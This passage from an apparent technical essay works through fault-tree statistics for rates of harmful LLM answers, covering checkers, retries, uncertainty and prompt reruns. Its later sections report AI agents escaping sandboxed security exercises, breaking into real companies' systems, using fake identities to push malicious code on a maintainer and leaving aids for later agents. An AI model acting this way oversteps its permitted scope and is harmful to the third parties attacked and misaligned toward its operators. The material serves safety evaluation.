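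For a model with a checker, θ_A is p(x) and θ_B is the checker's miss rate on harmful answers to x. In the worked tree, the product of the means is 1.5 per million and the covariance adds 7.0, for a total of 8.5. A different checker might miss 20% of harmful answers to ordinary requests but only 10% of those to sensitive ones. Its average miss rate over requests would be 20%, four times that of the first checker, yet it would let through only 4.0 harmful answers per million requests, because it misses fewer on the sensitive requests, where the model fails most often. The covariance would then be negative, and multiplying the averages would overestimate the rate at 6.0 per million.

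The search for faults in a finished program is a closer parallel to the checker. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), each fault has some probability of escaping a given procedure, such as a round of testing. Unless all faults are equally hard to find, a fault that escaped once is probably one of the harder ones, so repeating the procedure finds fewer faults than independence would predict. Two different procedures can do better or worse than independence would predict, depending on how their escape probabilities covary across faults. The same reasoning applies to running one filter twice on an answer or running two filters of different designs.

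Negative covariance seems to be rare among programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs, and negative only in a rather contrived test with deliberately planted errors. The review concludes that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative value in a real application. It also warns that two programs written by very different methods can be worse as a pair than two written by the better method, if the other method is much less reliable. An operator choosing a checker can measure the covariance instead of assuming it, by having a tester run the model and each candidate on the same prompts.

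### Sending the request five times

The worked tree so far has one draw per request. Suppose that software now sends each sensitive request five times, whatever comes back, and each ordinary request once. A single attempt at a sensitive request delivers harm with probability 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, so five attempts deliver at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.992⁵, or 0.039. Multiplying by the 0.1% share of sensitive requests and adding 0.5 for the ordinary ones gives about 40 per million original requests. (If the software resends only after a block or a refusal, the retry formulas replace this one.)

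The two-part event requires stronger assumptions here than before. The calculation treats all sensitive prompts as alike, each with p(x) = 0.02, and assumes that the checker's verdicts on the five answers are independent. The following table shows how the number of original requests per million that lead to at least one delivered harm changes when either assumption fails, with the averages for sensitive prompts kept at 0.02 and 0.4.

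| Model on sensitive prompts | Checker on sensitive prompts | One send | Five sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p(x) = 0.02 | Misses 40% of harmful answers to each prompt | 8.5 | 40 |
| Every prompt has p(x) = 0.02 | Misses all of them on 40% of prompts, none on the rest | 8.5 | 39 |
| 2% of prompts always fail | Misses 40% of harmful answers to each prompt | 8.5 | 19 |
| 2% of prompts always fail | Misses all of them on 40% of prompts, none on the rest | 8.5 | 8.5 |

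With one send, the four cases are identical. With five, the result depends mostly on whether the model's failures are spread across prompts or always occur on the same ones. The figure of 40 is the highest of the four, as expected when every prompt has the average risk. If the analyst needs a more accurate estimate than this upper figure, the tester can send each prompt in a sample of sensitive prompts through the model and checker together five times, then count the prompts with at least one harmful output delivered. At a rate of 0.039, the count would be about 39 per thousand prompts.

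The share of sensitive requests must use the same unit as the rest of the branch. In a log that counts every send, sensitive requests would make up 0.5% of the traffic because each appears five times. An analyst who multiplies that share by the five-send probability counts the repeats twice and gets about 196 per million for the sensitive branch instead of 39.

Even with a single send, the tree is accurate only if the sensitive prompts on which the model fails most are no harder for the checker than the other sensitive prompts. Suppose instead that half of the sensitive prompts have p(x) = 0.038 and a miss rate of 70%, while the other half have p(x) = 0.002 and a miss rate of 10%. The averages are still 0.02 and 0.4, but the sensitive branch now contributes 13.4 per million instead of 8, and the total is 13.9.

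Whether the analyst needs this assumption depends on how the checker's miss rate was measured. A tester who ran the checker on a ready-made set of harmful answers, spread evenly over sensitive topics, would find a miss rate of 40% and would have to assume independence. If the tester instead collected the harmful answers this model gave to sensitive requests, the miss rate would be 67%. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.67 gives the right result for one send without assuming anything about the prompts within the kind.

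### One unknown number in two places

Two events can also be dependent because the analyst is unsure of a number they share, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned. Suppose the top event requires the model to fail on two unrelated requests from different customers. If the mean failure probability is m, the chance of both failures is m². If the analyst thinks m is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.003, that chance averages 5 per million, while squaring the best estimate of 0.002 gives 4 per million.

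Risk analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. As in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis, the mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by a variance. Their variance is between inputs and depends on the traffic, whereas this one is the variance of the analyst's beliefs about a single number, so enough testing removes it. If tests establish that m is 0.002, the chance of a double failure on unrelated requests is 4 per million and the correlation disappears. Testing cannot remove the 7.0 per million that the covariance adds to the worked tree, because sensitive requests would still be hard for both the model and the checker even if the analyst knew every probability exactly.

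If the two failures are on the same prompt and the analyst is unsure of the failure probabilities, the correct probability of both failures is the mean of p² over prompts, averaged again over the values of p that the analyst considers possible.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes dependence among unknown failure probabilities from dependence among task outcomes. Weak results on one programming language may lower an assessor's estimate of the probability of success on another, although each task still succeeds or fails independently once the probabilities are fixed.

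### Carrying uncertainty to the top

An analyst who is unsure of the numbers at the bottom of a tree should report a range at the top. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which here means repeating the whole calculation with different plausible inputs:

1. Draw a value for each unknown quantity from a distribution that describes the analyst's uncertainty about it.
2. Calculate the probability of the top event from those values.
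3. Repeat thousands of times and report the mean and spread of the results.

Within one repetition, a quantity must have the same value everywhere it appears. If the software draws m separately for two events that share it, the result loses the state-of-knowledge correlation and the calculated probability of the top event is too low. *Uncertainty analysis of reactor safety systems with statistically correlated failure data* notes that most fault tree evaluations up to then had treated the failure data for different components as uncorrelated. As an alternative to simulation, it approximates the mean and variance of the top event with a Taylor expansion that includes terms for the correlations.

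Some of this can be done by hand for the worked tree. Suppose a tester draws one answer to each of 1,000 sensitive prompts, and the model gives 20 harmful answers, of which the checker misses 8. The exact method for intervals gives a range of 0.012 to 0.031 for the model's failure probability and 0.19 to 0.64 for the checker's miss rate. The product of the two observed rates is the share of answers that delivered harm, 8 in 1,000, and the interval for that share is 0.0035 to 0.016. The sensitive branch therefore contributes between 3.5 and 16 harmful answers per million requests, if sensitive prompts do make up 0.1% of requests.

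The ordinary branch may be the larger source of uncertainty, even though its best estimate is only 0.5 delivered harms per million requests. Ordinary requests are so common that even a tiny failure probability on them matters. If the tester draws 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts and finds nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0003 on the failure probability. With a miss rate of 5%, that would mean as many as 15 delivered harms per million requests, nearly twice the best estimate for the sensitive branch. Measuring a probability as low as 0.00001 with ordinary sampling would take about a million answers.

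Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method, HIP-LLM, carries uncertainty upwards in a more systematic way. It divides a model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. The success probability of the whole model is

Σ W × Σ Ω × θ

Here θ is the probability of success in a subdomain, Ω is the subdomain's share of its domain, and W is the domain's share of all tasks. Eckhardt and Lee used θ differently, for the difficulty of an input. W × Ω is therefore the probability that a task falls in a given subdomain, and 1 − θ is the probability that the model fails on a task in that subdomain. These are the two parts of the basic event.

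HIP-LLM takes the number of successes in each subdomain as evidence and combines it with a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believed before seeing the counts. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so results in one affect the estimates for the others, and the estimate for a subdomain with few tests draws on results from the rest of the domain. Results in one domain do not affect the estimates for another.

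Since people may disagree about the prior, HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for a range of priors and reports the lowest and highest results at each level. The paper's example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A Beta prior with parameters a and b both equal to 2 gives an estimate of 0.36 for the probability of heads. For a and b each varying from 1 to 3, the paper reports a range of 0.31 to 0.38, but its formula, (3 + a) / (10 + a + b), gives a wider range of 0.29 to 0.43.

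HIP-LLM calculates the chance that the next n tasks all succeed by raising the unknown success probability to the power n and averaging the result over the assessor's uncertainty, which correctly handles the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose the assessor initially considers all success probabilities equally likely, then sees 98 successes in a row. The estimated failure probability is 0.01, and treating that estimate as certain would give a 63% chance of at least one failure in the next 100 tasks. Averaging over the uncertainty gives 50%, because success on the first few of those tasks makes higher success probabilities more likely.

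However, the method doesn't cover tasks that share a prompt. It assumes that each of the n tasks is drawn independently from the traffic, so using it for 100 sends of one prompt would overstate the chance of at least one failure. It also doesn't model a second event, such as a check, whose success depends on the kind of task. An analyst could still use its estimates for each kind of task as inputs to a tree like the one above.

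Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried it on four models with coding and reading comprehension benchmarks, and varied the assumed mix of tasks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55.2% on another. Its average accuracy would be 87% if nine tenths of the questions resembled the first benchmark, and 59% if nine tenths resembled the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%, so the same change lowers its average only from 89% to 85%. Knowing the mix of tasks a model will face therefore matters more when its accuracy varies more between tasks.

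The paper's structure is more useful than its results. In describing the fitted curves, the paper ranks GPT-4o above the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the second reading benchmark, but GPT-4o-mini has the higher accuracy in the listed results. In a simulation with a known true value and large samples, two of the three sets of HIP-LLM estimates have medians below the lower bounds of their own 90% intervals, which is impossible. The method also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

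Rare harms create two further difficulties that a test of accuracy doesn't reveal. First, with 10,000 safe answers and no failures, a prior that counts as a single earlier failure puts the estimate at about 0.0001, ten times the true value for ordinary requests in the worked tree. The estimate then reflects the prior rather than the data. Second, borrowing between subdomains can make an estimate too low. If sensitive requests share a domain with ordinary ones and the tester has tried only a few sensitive requests, the many safe answers to ordinary requests will lower the estimate for sensitive ones. Placing the two kinds in separate domains is safer.

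### Who decides what counts as a kind

The analyst chose the categories "ordinary" and "sensitive", and another analyst might use five categories or fifty. A sceptic could object that a probability that depends on such choices is no better than the single mean it replaces, and may be worse if the analyst can pick categories that give a convenient result.

Part of the reply is that the true probability of the top event doesn't depend on the kinds. Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review divides the chance that two versions both fail into three parts, for any way of sorting the demands into classes:

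P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance between classes + average covariance within classes

For the model and the checker in the worked tree, the three parts are 1.5, 7.0 and 0 per million. If half of the sensitive prompts are much harder for both, the third part becomes 5.4 and the total 13.9. Splitting the sensitive kind into those halves moves the 5.4 from the third part to the second and leaves the total unchanged. The choice of kinds affects only how much of the total the analyst has measured and how much they have assumed to be zero. If every exact prompt is its own kind, prompts cannot differ within a kind, and the analyst does not have to assume anything about such differences.

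Using coarse kinds also probably makes the estimated failure probability too low. The review argues that a narrow class of demands will usually pose similar problems to the designers of both versions, so the covariance within classes should be positive. If it is, adding up the classes as if failures were independent within each gives a lower limit on the true failure probability, and the review suggests that a regulator could refuse to accept any claim below that limit. An analyst who merges kinds to get a lower failure probability can therefore expect a reviewer who splits them again to find a higher one. The argument is weaker for a checker trained specifically on the model's worst failures, because the covariance within a kind could then be negative.

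Still, each kind of prompt added to the tree needs its own share of the traffic and its own test results. A tester with 10,000 safe answers and a single kind can put an upper bound of 0.0003 on the mean failure probability. If the same answers are divided evenly among 20 kinds, each kind has 500 and its bound is 0.006. A very detailed tree can therefore avoid questionable assumptions but have bounds too loose to be of much use.

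The analyst must also be able to identify a request's kind from the request alone. A category such as "prompts on which the model failed in testing" would have a failure probability near 1 by construction, and nobody could predict what share of next month's requests would fall into it. Some mislabelling is tolerable. If a classifier labels a tenth of the sensitive requests as ordinary, the calculated total for the worked tree falls from 8.5 to 7.8 per million, a small error for a fault tree.

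Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deliberately leave the categories to the assessor, and suggest that two domains which turn out to be related can become subdomains of a new, larger one. This is reasonable as long as the assessor tests the choice. One way to test it is to split the kind that contributes most to the top event by a feature that might affect both the model and the checker, such as the language of the request, and then recalculate. In the example above, splitting the sensitive kind raised the total from 8.5 to 13.9 per million. An assessor who needs only the order of magnitude could stop there, but a tenfold change would have meant that the original kinds were too coarse.

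## What rerunning the prompt shows after an incident

After an incident, the obvious next step is to send the same prompt again. Suppose a product gave a user a harmful answer, and an investigator reruns the prompt 20 times with fresh seeds and gets 20 safe answers. When a model samples its answers, this result is common even for prompts that are several times riskier than average, so it doesn't show that the harmful answer was a fluke or that the user made it up.

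### Why the prompt is not an average one

The investigator is looking at this prompt because it failed, which makes it more likely to be a risky one. If the model had answered it only once, the prompt's expected p(x) is therefore the repeat-failure probability. In the spread population, this is 0.1, compared with a mean p(x) of 0.01.

Earlier answers to the same prompt change the expected p(x). If the log contains 499 earlier safe answers, the expected p(x) in the spread population is 0.0022, less than a quarter of the mean. Searching the log before rerunning the prompt is worthwhile because old answers from the same model version and settings are as informative as new ones, once a judge has checked them.

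The incident should not go into the count. In the uniform population, an investigator who adds it to 20 reruns and divides by 21 gets 0.057 on average, nearly six times the true value. The reruns alone give an unbiased estimate, because the incident determined which prompt the investigator tested but did not affect the new draws.

### Twenty safe reruns

| Population | Expected p(x) after the incident | Chance of 20 safe reruns | Expected p(x) after 20 safe reruns |
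|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01 | 82% | 0.01 |
| Spread | 0.1 | 30% | 0.035 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0% | cannot happen |

In the uniform population, the chance of 20 safe answers in 20 reruns is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the investigator learns nothing about p(x) from them because it is 0.01 for every prompt. In the spread population, p(x) for a prompt that has failed once follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1.1 and 9.9, which has a mean of 0.1. Twenty safe answers raise the second parameter to 29.9, so the mean falls to 1.1 / 31, or 0.035. The chance of 20 safe answers is higher than 0.9²⁰, which is 12%, because many of the prompts that cause incidents have a p(x) well below 0.1.

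A single safe rerun shows that the prompt doesn't always fail. In the spread population, twenty safe reruns lower the probability that p(x) is above 0.1 from 39% to about 5%. But the prompt's expected p(x) is still three and a half times the population mean, and it would take 99 safe reruns to bring it down to 0.01.

An investigator rarely knows which population applies. Suppose they consider the three equally likely before the incident. They are still equally likely after it, because the incident had a probability of 0.01 in each. After 20 safe reruns, the uniform population has a 73% chance of applying and the spread population has a 27% chance. The expected p(x) drops from 0.37 to 0.017, mostly because the reruns rule out the all-or-nothing population.

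Safe reruns are also at most weak evidence that the user's report was false. In the uniform population they are no evidence, because 20 safe answers are equally likely whether or not the harmful one was real. In the spread population, they are about three times as likely if the report is false and the prompt is ordinary than if the report is true. An investigator who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the report was false would then raise that to 25%.

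The same arithmetic explains why people argue about screenshots of harmful answers. If 200 people each try a prompt once with p(x) = 0.01, about two will accurately report a harmful answer and the rest that they couldn't reproduce it.

### How many reruns a bound needs

When no rerun fails, the rule of three approximates the upper bound on the prompt's failure probability. For 20 reruns, the exact formula gives a bound of 0.14. An investigator planning the work needs to start with a chosen bound and calculate how many reruns it requires.

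| p(x) to rule out | Chance of 20 safe reruns at that p(x) | Safe reruns needed, 95% confidence | Safe reruns needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These numbers assume that no rerun fails. If p(x) is 0.003, there is only a 41% chance that 299 reruns will produce no failures, so an investigator trying to show that p(x) is below 0.01 will probably not succeed on the first attempt, even though the claim is true.

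After one failure in 299 reruns, an investigator might extend the test to 473, since one failure in 473 still gives a 95% upper bound of 0.01. But stopping at 299 if there are no failures, and continuing to 473 if there is one, gives the prompt two chances to pass. If p(x) is exactly 0.01, the prompt passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The investigator can allow for this by choosing the stopping rule and calculating its error rate before the first rerun. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers an open-source tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

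### What to save

A rerun estimates the p(x) behind the incident only if x and the settings are the same. The user's message is seldom enough.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The full input in its original order, including the system prompt, earlier turns and documents | A different input is a different prompt |
| Any summary that the software substituted for earlier turns | The model received the summary, not the turns |
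| Tool results, such as web pages and database records | The sources may have changed since |
| Temperature, top-p and length limits | They change the distribution of answers |
| The model version, and which model answered if the product switches between models | Each model has its own p(x) |
| Filter verdicts and the number of attempts | The user may have seen the fifth draw, not the first |
| The seed and the serving software's version, where available | They allow a replay of the original draw |

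Anthropic provides unusually detailed evidence for the first three rows. In 2026 it investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. For three of the incidents, the company resumed the saved transcripts many times from chosen points, sometimes after editing them.

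In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came at the end of the input, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and 40% when three turns did. Without the reminder, the model stopped in none of the replays. An investigator who saved every message but lost their order could therefore measure a very different rate.

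Small details of the input also affected the results. In another transcript, the model stopped in 5.5% of replays, but in none after a real company's name was replaced with a fictitious one. The Mythos 5 run was so long that the software twice compacted the earlier conversation into a shorter form. After the second compaction, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged possible real-world effects rose from almost zero to about 40%. Rebuilding the input from the complete log, without the compactions, would therefore test a prompt that the model never received.

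Saved tool results help only until a rerun takes a different action from the original run. After that, the investigator needs results that nobody recorded. Anthropic had another Claude model simulate them, and acknowledges that this cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly. Using the live internet is no better, because the pages may have changed and the rerun could repeat the harm.

### Replaying one draw and estimating a rate

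With the seed, the investigator can try to replay the original draw. If the harmful answer reappears word for word, the saved input, settings and version are almost certainly the right ones. If it doesn't, something is missing from the saved record or rounding has changed a token. Either way, a replay gives almost no information about how often the prompt fails. A thousand replays with one seed could all be harmful for a prompt with p(x) = 0.001, because they repeat a single draw. To estimate the rate, the investigator needs to rerun the prompt with fresh seeds.

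Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can check the saved input against the logged answer, even without a seed. They feed in both and look up the probability the model gave to each token of the answer. If top-p truncation would have removed one of those tokens by a wide margin, the saved input and settings cannot have produced the answer. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact answer, which is a lower bound on p(x). This bound is useless for a long answer, because the exact wording can be very unlikely even when harmful answers are common. For 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9, the bound is less than one in a billion.

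A single run can also be falsely reassuring. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model broke into the systems of unrelated companies, came across a real company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic resumed the transcript at that point and let each replay continue for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. The investigators had picked this point because the model stopped there, so here the selection effect made the model look more cautious than it was.

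Anthropic adds that a low stopping rate at one point doesn't show whether the model would have stopped eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth, and it can't find out by resuming from one point for ten actions.

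Replays from the middle of a transcript also measure a conditional probability. Mythos 5 went ahead with its harmful plan in about 77% of one-turn replays that started at the point where it had committed to the plan. Anthropic notes that some of the misbehaviour in its replays may continue what was already in the transcript. For a fault tree, the investigator would have to multiply the 77% by the chance that a run reaches that point. If one run in 50 did, this route would contribute a failure probability of about 0.015 per run.

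### Nineteen actions in ten runs

When an agent takes many actions per run, the investigator has to decide what to count. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times on seven models in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

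Some of the 19 actions came from the same run, so they are not all independent events. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run, and OpenAI says it was looking for a way into the simulated network at the time. The other 17 must therefore have come from nine runs of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Share of runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
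| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Dividing Mythos 5's 17 actions by its 43 runs gives 40%, almost twice the share of runs that went wrong. If the actions had fallen on the runs independently, about 14 runs would have contained at least one. AISI says the cases arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

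The runs are not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and AISI reports that later agents found and used them. Without that help, some of the nine runs might have had no incident. In that case, 21% overstates the failure probability of a run that starts fresh, and the intervals are too narrow because they assume independence.

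The runs didn't all have the same prompt either. They covered two versions of the exercise, and in some of them a faulty instruction led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions, so the fault doesn't explain all of them. But 21% is an average over several situations, and fixing the instruction would change it by an unknown amount. AISI has since worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents left behind, so an agent in a rerun today would find different material online.

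### A test that starts from an incident

AISI later built simulations in which models could attempt the same kind of attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. The article doesn't give run counts, but the smallest equal number of runs that would produce both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, the exact intervals are 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.5 could still have a rate of up to 6% with that many runs.

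These rates come from a situation the testers chose because something similar had already gone wrong. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made an attack more likely. The 29.2% is therefore closer to the probability that a failure repeats than to the average failure rate in ordinary use.

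OpenAI says its own alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct despite the apparent contradiction, because a model can have a lower mean than its predecessor and a higher p(x) on a particular prompt. AISI also acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is in a simulation.

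### Incidents that did and did not come back

Anthropic also tried to recreate the incidents from scratch in simulated environments. In one scenario, the model was given a security exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, respectively.

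These figures show that the behaviour is repeatable, but the absolute rates are less reliable. An automated tester simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the situation varied from run to run, and Anthropic expects the rates to be higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In all the harmful runs, the model also treated the situation as fake in some way, which was correct because the situation was simulated.

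A second scenario followed parts of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. None of the eight production Claude models attacked the simulated site. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs, with an interval from about 26% to 52%. The width of that interval suggests around 50 runs. If each production model was also run about 50 times, seeing no attacks is consistent with a true attack rate of up to 6%.

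This failure to reproduce is even weaker evidence about the original incident than a clean rerun would be. The models came from a different company and the attack was simplified, so neither the model nor x was the same. The experiment does show that the simulated attack was possible, since one variant carried it out, and that the production models rarely or never did so.

### From the reruns to a remedy

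The investigator can usually tell whether the cause was a fault specific to the prompt, a low failure rate across many prompts, or a retry policy that multiplied a small risk.

A fault specific to the prompt produces a high failure rate when the prompt is rerun. In Anthropic's incident with Claude Opus 4.7, the model attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one exercise. The company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. When Anthropic resumed one transcript, the model accessed the company's system in about 69% of replays, often only to read pages or data. The rate was still 67% after Anthropic added a record showing that the company was a long-established business. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. These results suggest that telling the model clearly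 what it has permission to access would reduce such failures.

When the failure rate is that high, checking a repair takes only a few replays. If the note had made no difference, five clean replays in a row would happen only 0.3% of the time. The check should also cover other wordings and similar situations. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every one-turn replay of the Mythos 5 transcript but almost always went ahead on the research model's transcript.

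If hundreds of reruns are clean and the saved input is complete, the incident probably came from a low failure rate that many prompts share. Suppose every prompt has p(x) = 0.0001 and the product answers 20,000 requests a day. The product will give about two harmful answers a day, nearly always to different prompts. Blocking the prompt that caused the incident would barely reduce that number. Nor would 20 clean reruns of that prompt after a repair be evidence that the repair worked, since 20 clean reruns were almost certain before it. The repair has to lower the mean failure probability across prompts, for example through better training or an output filter, and testing it requires many prompts.

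The log can help find other cases if the search is thorough. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. Dividing the seven runs in the incidents by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because the scan deliberately included many kinds of transcript in which such an incident was very unlikely.

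An investigator who reruns only the model will not see the effect of a retry policy. In the toy example from the start, 20 reruns of the model alone would all be safe 92% of the time, but software that retried every refusal without limit would return a harmful response to 60% of requests. The investigator can detect this by also running the prompt through the whole product. If the product fails far more often than the model, the retry rule is the first thing to change.
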